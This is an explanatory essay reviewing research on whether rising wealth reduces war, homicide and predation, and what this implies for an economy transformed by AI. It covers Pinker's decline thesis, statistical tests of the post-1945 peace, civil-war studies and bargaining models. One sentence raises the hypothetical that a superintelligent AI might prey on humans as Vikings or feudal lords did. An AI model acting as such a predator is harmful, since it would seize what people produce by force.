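# Does material abundance reduce violence and predation, and what follows for transformative AI?

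## What would it mean for wealth to reduce violence and predation?

Economists and political scientists have long asked whether people, and the states that rule them, use less force as they grow richer. Their evidence is spread across research on crime, civil war, relations between states, democracy and oil wealth. The question has taken a new form because many researchers think artificial intelligence could make the world far richer within decades or sooner. Some people expect that wealth to give rulers and criminals less reason to use force, while others expect it to increase what they can gain by force.

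MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say that rising incomes seem to make war less likely and democracy more likely, and that richer societies invest more in safety. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that wealth from AI will have the opposite effect, because states and firms that depend on it will lose their reasons to look after ordinary people, much as some governments that depend on oil have.

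The Forethought claim rests on an argument about risk. Most people dislike gambling with what they have, and economists measure this with an index of relative risk aversion, which a US federal guideline for cost-benefit analysis put at 1.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that people grow more cautious as they grow richer, even in proportion to their wealth. The inference works better for lives than for money. If the index stays fixed, people will give up the same share of their income to avoid a given percentage gamble, however rich they are. But if the index is above 1, the value they put on staying alive rises faster than their income, because extra consumption quickly loses value while an extra year of life does not. A ruler who expects others to die instead may feel little of this added caution.

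### Violence and predation

Violence is the use of force with intent to harm. The World Health Organization distinguishes self-directed, interpersonal and collective violence, according to *Violence*, a reference page from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR). The dispute about wealth concerns what people do to others, so it excludes suicide and self-harm.

Predation, or appropriation, means using force or threats to take what others have produced or own. The economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts into either producing goods or taking goods that others have produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, complain that economists then spent a century studying production and exchange and left appropriation out of their models.

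Violence and predation overlap, but each occurs without the other. A man may stab a rival in a bar and take nothing. A feudal lord may collect tribute for years without violence, because the serfs know he would use it if they refused. Grossman and Kim (2009), in *Predation and production*, cite the Vikings and the Mongols as peoples who at some stages seem to have lived purely by taking from others. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) groups Viking raiders, feudal lords and grasping governments together, and considers whether an AI system much stronger than humans would behave as they did.

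A count of deaths therefore misses a good deal of predation, as well as the money spent on preventing it. *The Elusive Peace Dividend of Development Policy* (Rohner and Thoenig, 2021) reports that the average country spends slightly more than 2 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. It also cites a much broader estimate, 12.4 per cent of world income in 2017, which adds private security and the cost of dealing with violence after it happens. A world could have very few killings and still spend much of its new wealth on guards and missiles.

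Different kinds of violence have different perpetrators and victims, and wealth may affect each kind differently. Individuals and gangs commit most homicides and thefts. Rebels fight a government in a civil war, and governments fight each other in wars between states. Rule by force and forced labour can continue for generations with little open violence.

According to Rohner and Thoenig, about 76 per cent of the wars between 1946 and 2019 were civil wars without foreign intervention, 10 per cent were colonial wars or wars between states, and the rest were civil wars that foreign powers joined. Between 1945 and 1999, 127 civil wars killed some 16.2 million people and 25 wars between states killed 3.3 million, an average of roughly 130,000 deaths per war in both cases. Research on poverty and civil war therefore covers most recent wars, but it offers little guidance on whether the United States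 and China would fight. Falling crime and an end to rebellion also don't prove that a government has become gentler, because an efficient police force can suppress critics as well as burglars and rebels.

### What people mean by abundance

Abundance loosely means that the things people want are plentiful and cheap. Writers on AI use the word variously to mean high income, fast growth, wealth that everyone shares, or the end of scarcity, and a country can have any one of these without the others.

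The difference between being rich and growing fast matters for war. China in the 1990s was poor but grew fast, while Switzerland is rich and grows slowly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that growth might ease tensions between countries, but add that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. Both claims can be true in the same century, because a world that is getting richer may pass through a dangerous period in which one power overtakes another.

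Average income can rise without most people becoming richer. Suppose ten people earn 10 each, and one of them owns a machine that raises their combined income from 100 to 300, with the whole gain going to the owner. Average income triples, but the other nine still earn 10 and now live beside someone who earns 210. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, could concentrate the gains among a few.

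The claim that scarcity will end is stronger than any of these. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, made a version of it in Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. If AI helps to deliver fusion power, Hassabis argued, energy should cost next to nothing, desalination should provide clean water, and one side's gain in resources should no longer be another's loss. Hassabis called limited resources "a major source of conflict", though not the only one, and granted that people would probably still want power. Perrigo objected that land is finite. *AI and the Economy* (2026) supports this objection, arguing that AI may make design, analysis and prediction very cheap, but that land, energy and human time will remain limited. No amount of output can end competition for positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others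 do. For example, two rivals cannot both have military superiority.

### How wealth could act

Wealth could change the amount of violence through at least five channels, and they do not all push the same way.

Higher wages raise the opportunity cost of fighting or stealing, which is what a person gives up to do it. A farmhand earning good pay from the coffee harvest loses more by joining a rebel group than one with no work. This tends to discourage violence and theft, but only among people who have a wage to lose.

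Wealth also creates a motive for violence, because there is more to steal. An armed gang that ignored a village of subsistence farmers may raid it once somebody finds gold there. Economists call this the prize effect, or rapacity.

A richer government can also build a stronger state. If it pays its police and judges properly, it catches more thieves and deters more rebels, which makes peace between citizens more likely. But police can also extort money from citizens, so predation by rulers could rise or fall. Skaperdas and Vaidya therefore stress law, checks and balances, and the dispersal of power, as well as state capacity.

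A fourth channel is diminishing returns to wealth, since each extra unit is worth less to someone who already has more. A king with ten palaces gains little comfort from seizing an eleventh, so he has less reason to fight for it. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that even the prospect of vastly greater resources could weaken the motive for conflict, provided that people understand the prospect in advance.

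Wealth may also reduce violence by changing values. People who grow up safe and comfortable might come to find conquest shameful, as Europeans came to find duelling absurd. This would probably happen slowly, and it is the hardest channel to measure.

Wages and loot often rise together, and then their effects can cancel out. Bruner and Oxoby (2008), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, work through a small model of this. Two players each hold an endowment *E* and divide it between productive investment, defence and attack. (They may also consume it at once, but with productive enough investment they do not.) Every unit invested returns *A* units. A player who spends *x* on defence against a rival who spends *z* on attack keeps this share of the return:

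π*x* / (π*x* + *z*)

Here π is the strength of property rights, and a higher π makes a given amount of defence more effective. When each player responds as well as possible to the other, each spends *E*/(π + 3) on defence and the same amount on attack, and invests the rest. None of these amounts depends on the productivity term *A*. A rise in *A* increases the rewards for honest investment and theft in the same proportion, so nobody has a reason to move effort from one to the other. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had reached the same conclusion in 1991.

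With an endowment of 10 and π at 2, each player invests 6, spends 2 on defence and spends 2 on attack, whether investment triples the money or quintuples it. Each player takes a third of the other's return, so the amount each steals rises from 6 units when money triples to 10 when it quintuples, even though spending on attack stays the same. Doubling π to 4 cuts spending on attack to about 1.4 and raises investment to about 7.1.

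Bruner and Oxoby then had people play the game for laboratory money. Stronger property rights reduced spending on attack, and nearly all the saving went into investment, although spending on defence did not fall, contrary to the model's prediction. Higher productivity did not reduce the resources players put into conflict. The game pairs strangers with identical opportunities, so it isolates one mechanism but cannot be used to estimate how large that mechanism is in a real economy. The neutral result for productivity also depends on honest earnings and loot growing at the same rate. Theft becomes less attractive if wages grow faster than loot and more attractive if they grow more slowly.

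### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Wars cluster in poor countries. This pattern fits the idea that wealth prevents war, but it could also appear if wealth had no such effect.

Rohner and Thoenig report an estimate that the average civil war permanently lowers a country's output by 18 per cent. Suppose two countries would each have had an income of $5,000 a head, but one has a civil war for reasons unconnected with money and ends up at $4,100. A researcher who compares them afterwards will find the war in the poorer country and may wrongly conclude that poverty caused it. Repeated wars can compound the error, and two thirds of civil conflicts since 1945 broke out in countries that had more than one. Another factor may also produce both peace and prosperity. Honest courts, for example, encourage people to invest and let them settle quarrels without guns.

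Researchers cannot give wealth to some countries and not others, so they look for natural experiments, in which outside events change incomes for reasons unrelated to the conflict. For example, fighting does not cause drought, so if fighting increases after a drought ruins the harvest, the fighting did not cause the loss of income. Researchers also use changes in world prices. In a study that Rohner and Thoenig cite, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that a fall in the price of coffee lowered wages in Colombia's coffee regions and increased violence there.

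Early studies compared whole countries and reached conflicting conclusions about how commodity prices affect conflict. Rohner and Thoenig think that newer data on districts within countries have settled most of the argument, and that poverty and war do cause each other. It is harder to tell why poverty leads to war, because a bad harvest has two effects that would both increase fighting. Farmhands give up less income by rebelling, and the government has less money for soldiers. The recent work they cite favours the first explanation, known as opportunity cost.

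Such evidence can be extrapolated only so far. A drought or a price slump lasts for a season or a few years and mostly affects poor people who work the land. Nobody has observed a natural experiment in which a rich country's income rises tenfold and stays there.

### Why wealth from AI may be different

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser defines it in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a high bar, because on Muehlhauser's six measures of human power and well-being, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. AI that took over most of the work people now do would presumably meet this definition.

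Such wealth could arrive much faster than any before it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably deliver a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They use a toy formula to show how accelerating growth can widen a small lead. In their example, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, but one is a single period ahead. The leader starts out 2.7 times as large as the follower, and is 20 times as large after one period and about 150 times as large after two. Growth that enriches both sides can therefore leave one at the other's mercy, though the numbers aren't a forecast, because real economies run into shortages of energy and materials, and ideas leak to rivals.

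Ownership may also be more concentrated. Drago and Laine expect control to rest with a few AI companies, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes that inequality will surge and that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, will fall. In that case there is more to steal while wages shrink, so the two effects that cancelled out in Bruner and Oxoby's game no longer do.

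Industrial growth also depended on workers, taxpayers and conscripts, who could make trouble if rulers treated them badly enough. Perrigo put it to Hassabis that Western citizens had won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour or threaten to overthrow the state, and that AI might end both powers. Hassabis replied, "Maybe," and suggested that something better than democracy might replace it. An economy that runs without human workers would at least give nobody a reason to enslave them. It would also remove a deterrent to crime and rebellion, the risk of losing one's wage, unless people had some other income they could lose by turning to violence.

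## Has violence fallen as the world has grown richer?

World income per head is more than ten times what it was in 1820. If wealth reliably makes people less violent, they should kill one another much less often now than in 1820, and the rate of killing should have fallen at about the time incomes rose.

*The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, makes the best-known case that violence has declined, covering everything from tribal raids and murder to slavery and world war. Pinker attributes the decline mostly to effective states, trade and changes in moral outlook, and lists affluence among the forces whose effect on violence has been inconsistent. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, he added that the various declines "do not constitute a single phenomenon".

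### The evidence for a long decline

For societies without a state, Pinker relied on skeletons and on ethnographers' records of how people in tribes died. Violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths on average at the burial sites in the book, while battle caused about 0.7 per cent of deaths in the twentieth century. Critics complained that the twentieth-century figure leaves out famine and disease, but Pinker replied in *Response to the book review symposium* that even tripling or quadrupling it would hardly narrow the gap.

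The figures for murder are better. The criminologist Manuel Eisner gathered estimates from coroners' rolls and court records across Western Europe. In England the homicide rate was roughly 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 7 in the sixteenth, 5 in the seventeenth, 1.5 in the eighteenth and below 1 by the early twentieth. Medieval population figures are rough, and modern surgeons save many stabbing victims who would once have died. But surgery improved little before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain the earlier fall.

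Pinker's case that war has declined rests on the years since 1945. Fighting killed almost 30 people per 100,000 a year during the Korean War and fewer than 1 per 100,000 in the early 2000s. A research summary from PoliSciData, using revised estimates of battle deaths for 1900 to 2002, likewise shows the risk of dying in battle falling after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The great powers have also stopped fighting one another directly, a change the historian John Gaddis named the "long peace".

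### How violent was prehistory?

The archaeological average depends on which sites go into it. Archaeologists are more likely to publish a massacre than a cemetery with no signs of violence, and a list compiled from studies of ancient warfare will include few peaceful villages. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson criticized Pinker's list on these grounds, and argued that some entries rested on very few violent deaths. Small groups also produce extreme percentages. A band of 50 that loses 5 people in a raid has lost 10% of its members, a larger share than most modern nations lost in either world war.

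In Why Evolution Is True's *Steve Pinker demolishes John Horgan's view of war* (2016), Pinker argued that Ferguson and other sceptics could define prehistoric war out of existence only by leaving out feuds, raids and individual murders. Researchers have documented collective violence among many tribes that had no contact with one another, and at a 10,000-year-old site in Kenya. This is good evidence that people killed one another in groups before there were states, but it does not support the 15 per cent average. Pinker also objected that the "scattershot" remains of thinly spread bands could never prove that prehistory was peaceful, but those remains cannot provide a reliable death rate either.

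Even with a reliable rate, we would learn little about the effect of wealth, because early kingdoms differed from tribes mainly in having rulers, tax collectors and soldiers. Most of their peasants still lived close to subsistence. If killing fell when states appeared, that supports Pinker's argument about government.

### Is the peace since 1945 a trend?

In 1858 the English historian Henry Buckle wrote that war was "steadily declining", as Pasquale Cirillo recalls in *Forecasting* (2020). Buckle had some grounds for this, because Europe's great powers had fought one another only once since Waterloo, but the First World War began in 1914.

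Long quiet spells are weak evidence because wars vary so much in size. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to the data that Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, use. In the 1940s the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found that it fits those with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability of a war that kills *x* soldiers is proportional to

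*x*^(−1.53)

About 30 per cent of wars that exceed a given size should therefore also exceed ten times that size. Of the wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 per cent should kill at least 100,000, about 9 per cent at least a million, and nearly 3 per cent at least ten million. So a century's death toll depends mostly on whether one or two wars grow enormous.

Clauset then asked whether luck alone could produce the long peace. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, meaning at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, ten of them from 1914 onwards, and only five began between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated many alternative histories by keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars and redrawing their sizes at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as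 quiet as the one after 1940.

If large wars keep arriving at the post-war pace of one every 12.8 years, about another century must pass after 2003 before luck becomes an implausible explanation by the usual statistical standard. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset's range as 100 to 140 years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller had earlier suggested 70 to 75 more years without a very big war, in an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*

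Cirillo and Taleb (2015) reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 and found that those with more than 5 million victims began 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52 per cent. They concluded that the data provide no evidence for or against a structural change. They also estimated that the true average toll of a large war is about twice the average in the record, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet.

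Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) recount in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* that Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that nobody should conclude war is unchanged without directly comparing the years before and after 1945. Such a comparison is more favourable to Pinker than Clauset's test, which allows the quiet spell to fall anywhere in the record. If each of the 24 large wars had been equally likely to begin in any year from 1823 to 2003, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of five or fewer beginning after 1939. That is suggestive, but it somewhat overstates the evidence for a decline, because anyone who picks 1940 as the dividing line already knows when the world wars happened. Clauset also concedes that, with so few large wars, the test could miss a real change unless it was dramatic.

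Fagan and colleagues let an algorithm identify when the pattern of war deaths changed. It found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994, whether they used raw deaths or deaths relative to world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check? (2020)* found that the choice of measure mattered more, with little sign of a decline in raw deaths but evidence of a fall in deaths relative to population after about 1947.

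Pinker prefers deaths per head because they measure the danger to an ordinary person. Clauset objects that they are a poor guide to whether states have become more peaceful. Dividing by world population assumes, in effect, that war deaths rise with it, so that doubling the number of Canadians would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Population has also grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always shows a decline. Both points are sound, because a person's risk of dying in war can fall while governments remain just as willing to fight.

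Pinker also replied that the long peace describes what great powers and developed countries have done since 1945, and that he had repeatedly said in the book that another catastrophe was possible. He argued that war could have become less likely even as the worst possible war became more destructive. He also cited changes in behaviour: states had almost stopped conquering territory, they conscripted fewer people and spent less of their income on armies, and rich democracies no longer planned for war with one another.

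This last argument is the strongest because it does not depend on counting a few huge wars, but part of it has become less convincing. Pinker thought it implausible that a war between France and Germany or a Russian invasion of Europe was still as likely as in the past. War between France and Germany still looks absurd, but Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* (2019) answers Pinker, looked for three kinds of decline. Braumoeller told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the tests showed a fall only in the rate at which states start conflicts, and only at the end of the Cold War. Excluding the world wars, the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then dropped by more than half, according to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019).

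The deadliness of wars showed no decline. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives Braumoeller's estimate that, if humans keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13 per cent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. That is about a 1 in 360 chance for each war.

Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts that war between states did not become rarer during the Cold War. The standard data even omit several wars after 1945, such as fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s. But Reiter points out that, as of 2020, no war between states had begun since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and that the world had not gone seventeen years without a new one since before Napoleon.

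### Did violence fall when incomes rose?

Braumoeller's figures fit badly with the idea that wealth prevents war, because states started more conflicts while much of the world was first becoming rich. The world wars fit even worse, because Britain, Germany, France and the United States were among the richest countries in 1914, and their factories allowed them to arm millions of men. Pinker agrees that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, while Europe pulled ahead of most of the world in wealth.

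Incomes rose quickly after 1945, but the great powers stopped fighting one another before most of that growth happened. Nuclear weapons, alliances, trade and democracy could also explain the peace. Wealth explains differences between places better than changes over time. Western Europe became peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Clauset suggests that these two changes may have cancelled out in the world total.

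The timing of the fall in homicide also doesn't match the growth of incomes. By Eisner's figures, English homicide fell by more than three quarters between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, yet the usual reconstructions put English income per head in 1650 hardly higher than in 1400. The rate fell again, to about 1.5 per 100,000 people a year, before factories had spread. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, homicide rose in much of Western Europe and North America while incomes were growing. Eisner and Pinker both draw on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought that Europeans learned self-control as kings took over the punishment of wrongs that families had once avenged.

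Falling violence may also have helped to make Europe rich, because merchants who don't fear robbery on the road can trade farther from home.

### War deaths in the 2020s

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps the counts of armed conflict that most researchers use. Its figures for 2025, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, show 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people that year, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

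*Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that about 153,000 of the dead were killed in fighting that involved a state. That is just under 2 per 100,000 people, at least double the rate Pinker gives for the early 2000s but far below the rate during the Korean War. Rustad also reports more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty combined.

The rise in conflicts between states is especially worrying. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to subside once they become very large, whereas wars between states remain at risk of escalating. Since 1946, the average war between states has killed about 93,000 soldiers, and the average civil war about 21,000.

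### Why the counts disagree

Rustad works at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which builds its annual report on UCDP's data, so the two organisations' totals match. Rustad's 153,000 deaths, plus 14,500 in fights between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, and 76,500 civilians whom armed groups killed deliberately, add up to 244,000. PRIO's press release rounds this total to 245,000 and calls all of it "battle-related", although nearly a third of the victims died in deliberate attacks on civilians. The abstract of Rustad's report gives more than 255,000, which matches neither the sum of the parts nor UCDP's total and is probably a mistake.

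Only two years since 1989 were deadlier than 2025, namely 1994 and 2021, as DW (2026) reports. PRIO therefore calls 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989, while UCDP calls it the second deadliest since 1994 because its count excludes 1994 itself.

UCDP also revises its estimates as evidence comes in. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) reported UCDP's first total for 2024, almost 160,000 deaths. PRIO now gives 188,000. On the newer figure, deaths rose by about 57,000 in 2025. Deliberate killings of civilians account for the entire increase. They rose by about 62,000, from 14,200 to 76,500, while other deaths fell slightly. Most of the rise came from massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher after a paramilitary force captured it.

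The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* appears to contradict this. It reports that documented civilian deaths in conflict fell by 23 per cent in 2025, from 48,011 to 37,163. UCDP's figure for killings of civilians rose by more than 400 per cent in the same year.

The figures differ partly because UCDP and the UN count different deaths. UCDP's figure covers "one-sided violence", meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or organized group. If a shell aimed at soldiers kills a family, UCDP counts the family among the battle deaths, while the UN counts them as civilians. Davies and colleagues warn that artillery and air strikes on cities make it especially hard to tell how many of the dead were civilians.

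The UN's figures are also weak evidence that war became safer for civilians in 2025. The 2024 figure includes deaths found in newly accessible records from Syria, and many of those deaths probably occurred in earlier years. For 2025, the UN could not establish whether another 13,165 victims were civilians or fighters. If all of them were civilians, the total would be about 50,300, and the fall would disappear. Even that total would be some 26,000 below UCDP's count of one-sided killings alone, so the UN's documented deaths must leave out many people whom UCDP counts.

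### Murder is still falling

Homicide still kills more people than war does. The UN puts the global homicide rate at 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015, which amounts to more than 400,000 deaths a year. Recently, war has increased while homicide has fallen, and the world grew richer throughout.

Richer regions are not always safer. Latin America and the Caribbean had 19.3 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, nearly seven times the rate in Central and Southern Asia, which is much poorer.

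The murder rate in the United States fell to 4.1 per 100,000 in 2025, the lowest since the mid-1950s, according to FBI figures reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Killings and other violent crimes dropped sharply in 2025* (2026). Violent crime had been falling in the United States since 2023 and has also been falling in Canada, but criminologists disagree about the cause. Americans are more than three times as rich per person as they were in the mid-1950s, yet the murder rate is about the same.

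## Do poor countries have more civil wars because they are poor?

Civil war has a clearer connection with poverty than any other kind of violence. Blattman and Miguel (2010), in *Civil War*, call the link one of the most robust in the literature. They ranked countries by income per head between 1960 and 2006 and found several times as many civil wars near the bottom as in the top quarter. Middle-income countries still faced a considerable risk. At the peak in the 1990s, more than a fifth of the world's countries had an active civil conflict, as did nearly a third of those in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region.

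Economic growth should make civil wars rarer if poverty itself causes them, but it may change little if something else makes countries both poor and violent.

War also causes poverty, but probably not enough of it to explain the whole link between poverty and civil war. Fearon (2010), in *Memo on Security, Governance, and Development*, argued that aid agencies and the press overstate how far war holds back poor countries. At that time, war was crippling development in Afghanistan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and doing serious harm in a few other countries, such as Iraq and Pakistan. Rohner and Thoenig think that researchers more often underestimate the harm, because they overlook what countries spend to prevent wars and the slow damage to schooling and trust. Even so, many countries are poor without having had a recent war.

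### Cheap recruits or weak states

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler explained the link by opportunity cost. Where farming pays badly, people give up less income by joining a rebellion, so rebel leaders can recruit them cheaply. According to the summary in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004), Collier and Hoeffler found that civil wars began more often where incomes were low, growth was slow, few boys attended secondary school and the economy relied on exports of raw materials. Democracies were no safer than other countries, which Collier and Hoeffler took as a sign that political grievances mattered less than money.

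The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin agreed that grievances were a poor guide to where civil wars happen, but thought that low income mattered because it leaves governments weak. A poor state has a badly equipped army and few roads, so it struggles to find guerrillas, especially in mountains. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2002) reported that ethnically or religiously diverse countries had no more civil wars than others with the same income. Resentment is too common to predict where war will break out, and Fearon and Laitin also point out that a small number of rebels can keep an insurgency going under the right conditions. This is a good argument against putting much weight on the average wage, because a movement that needs only a few hundred fighters can probably find them in a fairly prosperous country too, if the police can't catch them.

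The two accounts differ on how growth would prevent civil war. For Collier and Hoeffler, it must reach the people whom rebels might recruit. For Fearon and Laitin, it must reach the treasury, and the government must then spend the money on roads, police and soldiers. Fearon argued in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* that oil exporters tend to have weak states for their level of income, which helps to separate the effects of income and state strength. If income alone prevented civil war, the weakness of these states would not affect their risk.

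The two camps later moved closer together. Collier and Hoeffler first wrote of rebel "greed" and then of "opportunity". In *Beyond greed and grievance* (2009), they and Rohner proposed that rebellion will occur wherever it is feasible, a hypothesis Fearon and Laitin could largely accept.

### Could history explain both?

The economists Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol doubted that income had any effect, and in an earlier draft of *Poverty and Civil War* (2010) they called the relationship "spurious". When they controlled for every lasting difference between countries, in effect comparing each country with itself in other years, the link between poverty and civil war disappeared. They again found no effect when they compared countries with one another between 1960 and 2000 and controlled for two historical factors: how many European settlers had died of disease in each country, and how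 densely populated it was in 1500. Data from 1825 to 2000 gave the same result.

Economists are interested in settler deaths because Europeans seldom settled in large numbers where disease killed them. They more often set up regimes there to extract labour and minerals, with few legal protections for the population. Bad institutions could then have produced both poverty and war. Djankov and Reynal-Querol's *The colonial origins of Civil War* (2007) offers some support. A country with better property rights, rule of law and courts than three quarters of the sample had an incidence of civil war 38 percentage points lower than the median country. Income made no difference once the analysis included institutions.

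These results show that the raw correlation is weak evidence that poverty causes civil war, but they don't show that wealth has no effect. Chad was poorer than France in 1960 and is poorer today. A method that compares each country only with itself ignores that gap and uses only the smaller changes over time, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if Chad became as rich as France. Controlling for history can also hide an effect of poverty. If colonial rule made a country poor and poverty then led to war, colonial history would predict the war very well, and a regression could easily attribute poverty's effect to colonial history.

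### What happens when the rains fail

Miguel and colleagues used rainfall as a natural experiment. Farmers in the median sub-Saharan country irrigated only 1 per cent of their cropland, so a dry year usually meant a bad harvest and a weaker economy. The study covered 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. In 27 per cent of the country-years, fighting between a government and rebels killed at least 25 people.

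Miguel and colleagues found that when rainfall rose by 20 per cent from one year to the next, the economy grew by about one percentage point more, and conflict was about 2.4 percentage points less likely a year later. If rain affects conflict only through the economy, each extra point of growth lowers the risk of conflict by about two and a half points. They therefore estimated that a five-point drop in growth raises the chance of conflict in the following year by more than 12 points, an increase of nearly half.

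That is a very large effect, and rain was a weak predictor of growth. The usual test of that link gave a score of 4.5, and economists normally want at least 10.

Economic slumps raised the risk of conflict about as much in richer African countries as in poorer ones. Within Africa, a country's income level did not reliably predict conflict. Miguel and colleagues thought cheap recruits and weak states could both help explain their results, since a weak army gives underemployed young men the chance to fight.

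The economist Antonio Ciccone objected to the original study's use of year-to-year changes in rainfall, because rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. If a country gets 100 centimetres of rain, then 130, then 100 again, the third year counts as a fall of 23 per cent, although its rainfall was ordinary. Ciccone (2011), in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, looked at each year's rainfall separately and found that the original result came from high rainfall two years before a conflict, rather than low rainfall one year before it. Failed harvests could not easily explain that. In newer data up to 2009, rain and conflict had no robust connection.

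Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that Ciccone had tested the effect of rain on conflict without estimating the effect of growth. When they redid their own calculation using the amount of rain instead of its change from the year before, the estimated effect of one point of growth on conflict fell from about 2.6 points to 1.9 and narrowly missed statistical significance. They also suggested that people react to losing what they had the year before, so an ordinary year after a wet one may feel like a setback. After 1999, rain no longer predicted African growth, perhaps because farming had become less important, so the newer rain data are unlikely to be much help in estimating how growth affects war.

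The rainfall study is too fragile to settle the matter alone. Miguel and Satyanath themselves noted that revisions to the conflict and rainfall records were large enough to change results for the same years. Ciccone objected to the study's evidence, but his later work supports the idea that economic hardship can start wars. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) used world prices instead of rainfall and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the price shock to a country's farm exports cut the risk of a new civil war by about 30 per cent.

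It is less clear whether democracy protects a country from civil war during a slump. Brückner and Ciccone (2009), in *International Commodity Prices, Growth, and the Outbreak of Civil War*, found that civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely to start after the price of a country's main export fell, or after a downturn in the rich countries that bought its goods. A VoxEU column on an earlier version of the work reported that falling incomes raised the risk in autocracies but not in democracies, possibly because democracies help the groups that a recession hits hardest. This explanation is plausible, but Miguel and colleagues found no such difference, and the summary of the 2009 revision omits the claim. Only about 15 per cent of the country-years in the rainfall study were democratic, so a few cases could change the result.

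### Why the level of wealth might cancel out

In Bruner and Oxoby's game, productivity made no difference because the rewards of work and theft grew together. Fearon (2008) showed in *Economic development, insurgency, and civil war* that the same can happen in a civil war if the government gets all its revenue from taxing incomes. When incomes double, a rebel gives up twice the wage but fights for twice the tax revenue. This comparison leaves out the risk of being killed, which matters more to people as they grow richer and may still make them harder to recruit.

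In *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) accept that low wages cannot explain why poor countries have more wars, but argue that they do explain why wars follow slumps. A slump cuts what people lose by fighting this year, but victory still brings control of the country for many years, most of them after the slump has ended.

Their model has two groups, each of which produces *θ* this year. A group that attacks first wins with probability *p* and takes whatever both have produced, apart from a share *c* that the fighting destroys. The loser gets nothing. If *F* is what a group's future is worth in peace, and *W* is what the future is worth to a winner, neither group attacks as long as

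*θ* + *F* ≥ *p* × [2*θ*(1 − *c*) + *W*]

Suppose each group produces 100 in a normal year, and the future is worth ten normal years of output. Then *F* is 1,000, and *W*, which includes the other group's future, is 2,000. Fighting destroys half of this year's output, and whichever group strikes first wins 52 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Value of peace | Value of attacking | Better choice |
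|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1,100 | 1,092 | Peace |
| Twice as rich, permanently | 2,200 | 2,184 | Peace |
| Half as rich, permanently | 550 | 546 | Peace |
| Output halves for one year | 1,050 | 1,066 | Attack |

Permanent wealth and permanent poverty lead to the same choice between war and peace, because they change the payoffs of both in the same proportion. The one-year slump leads to war, even though people in that country are far richer over their lives than people in the permanently poor one.

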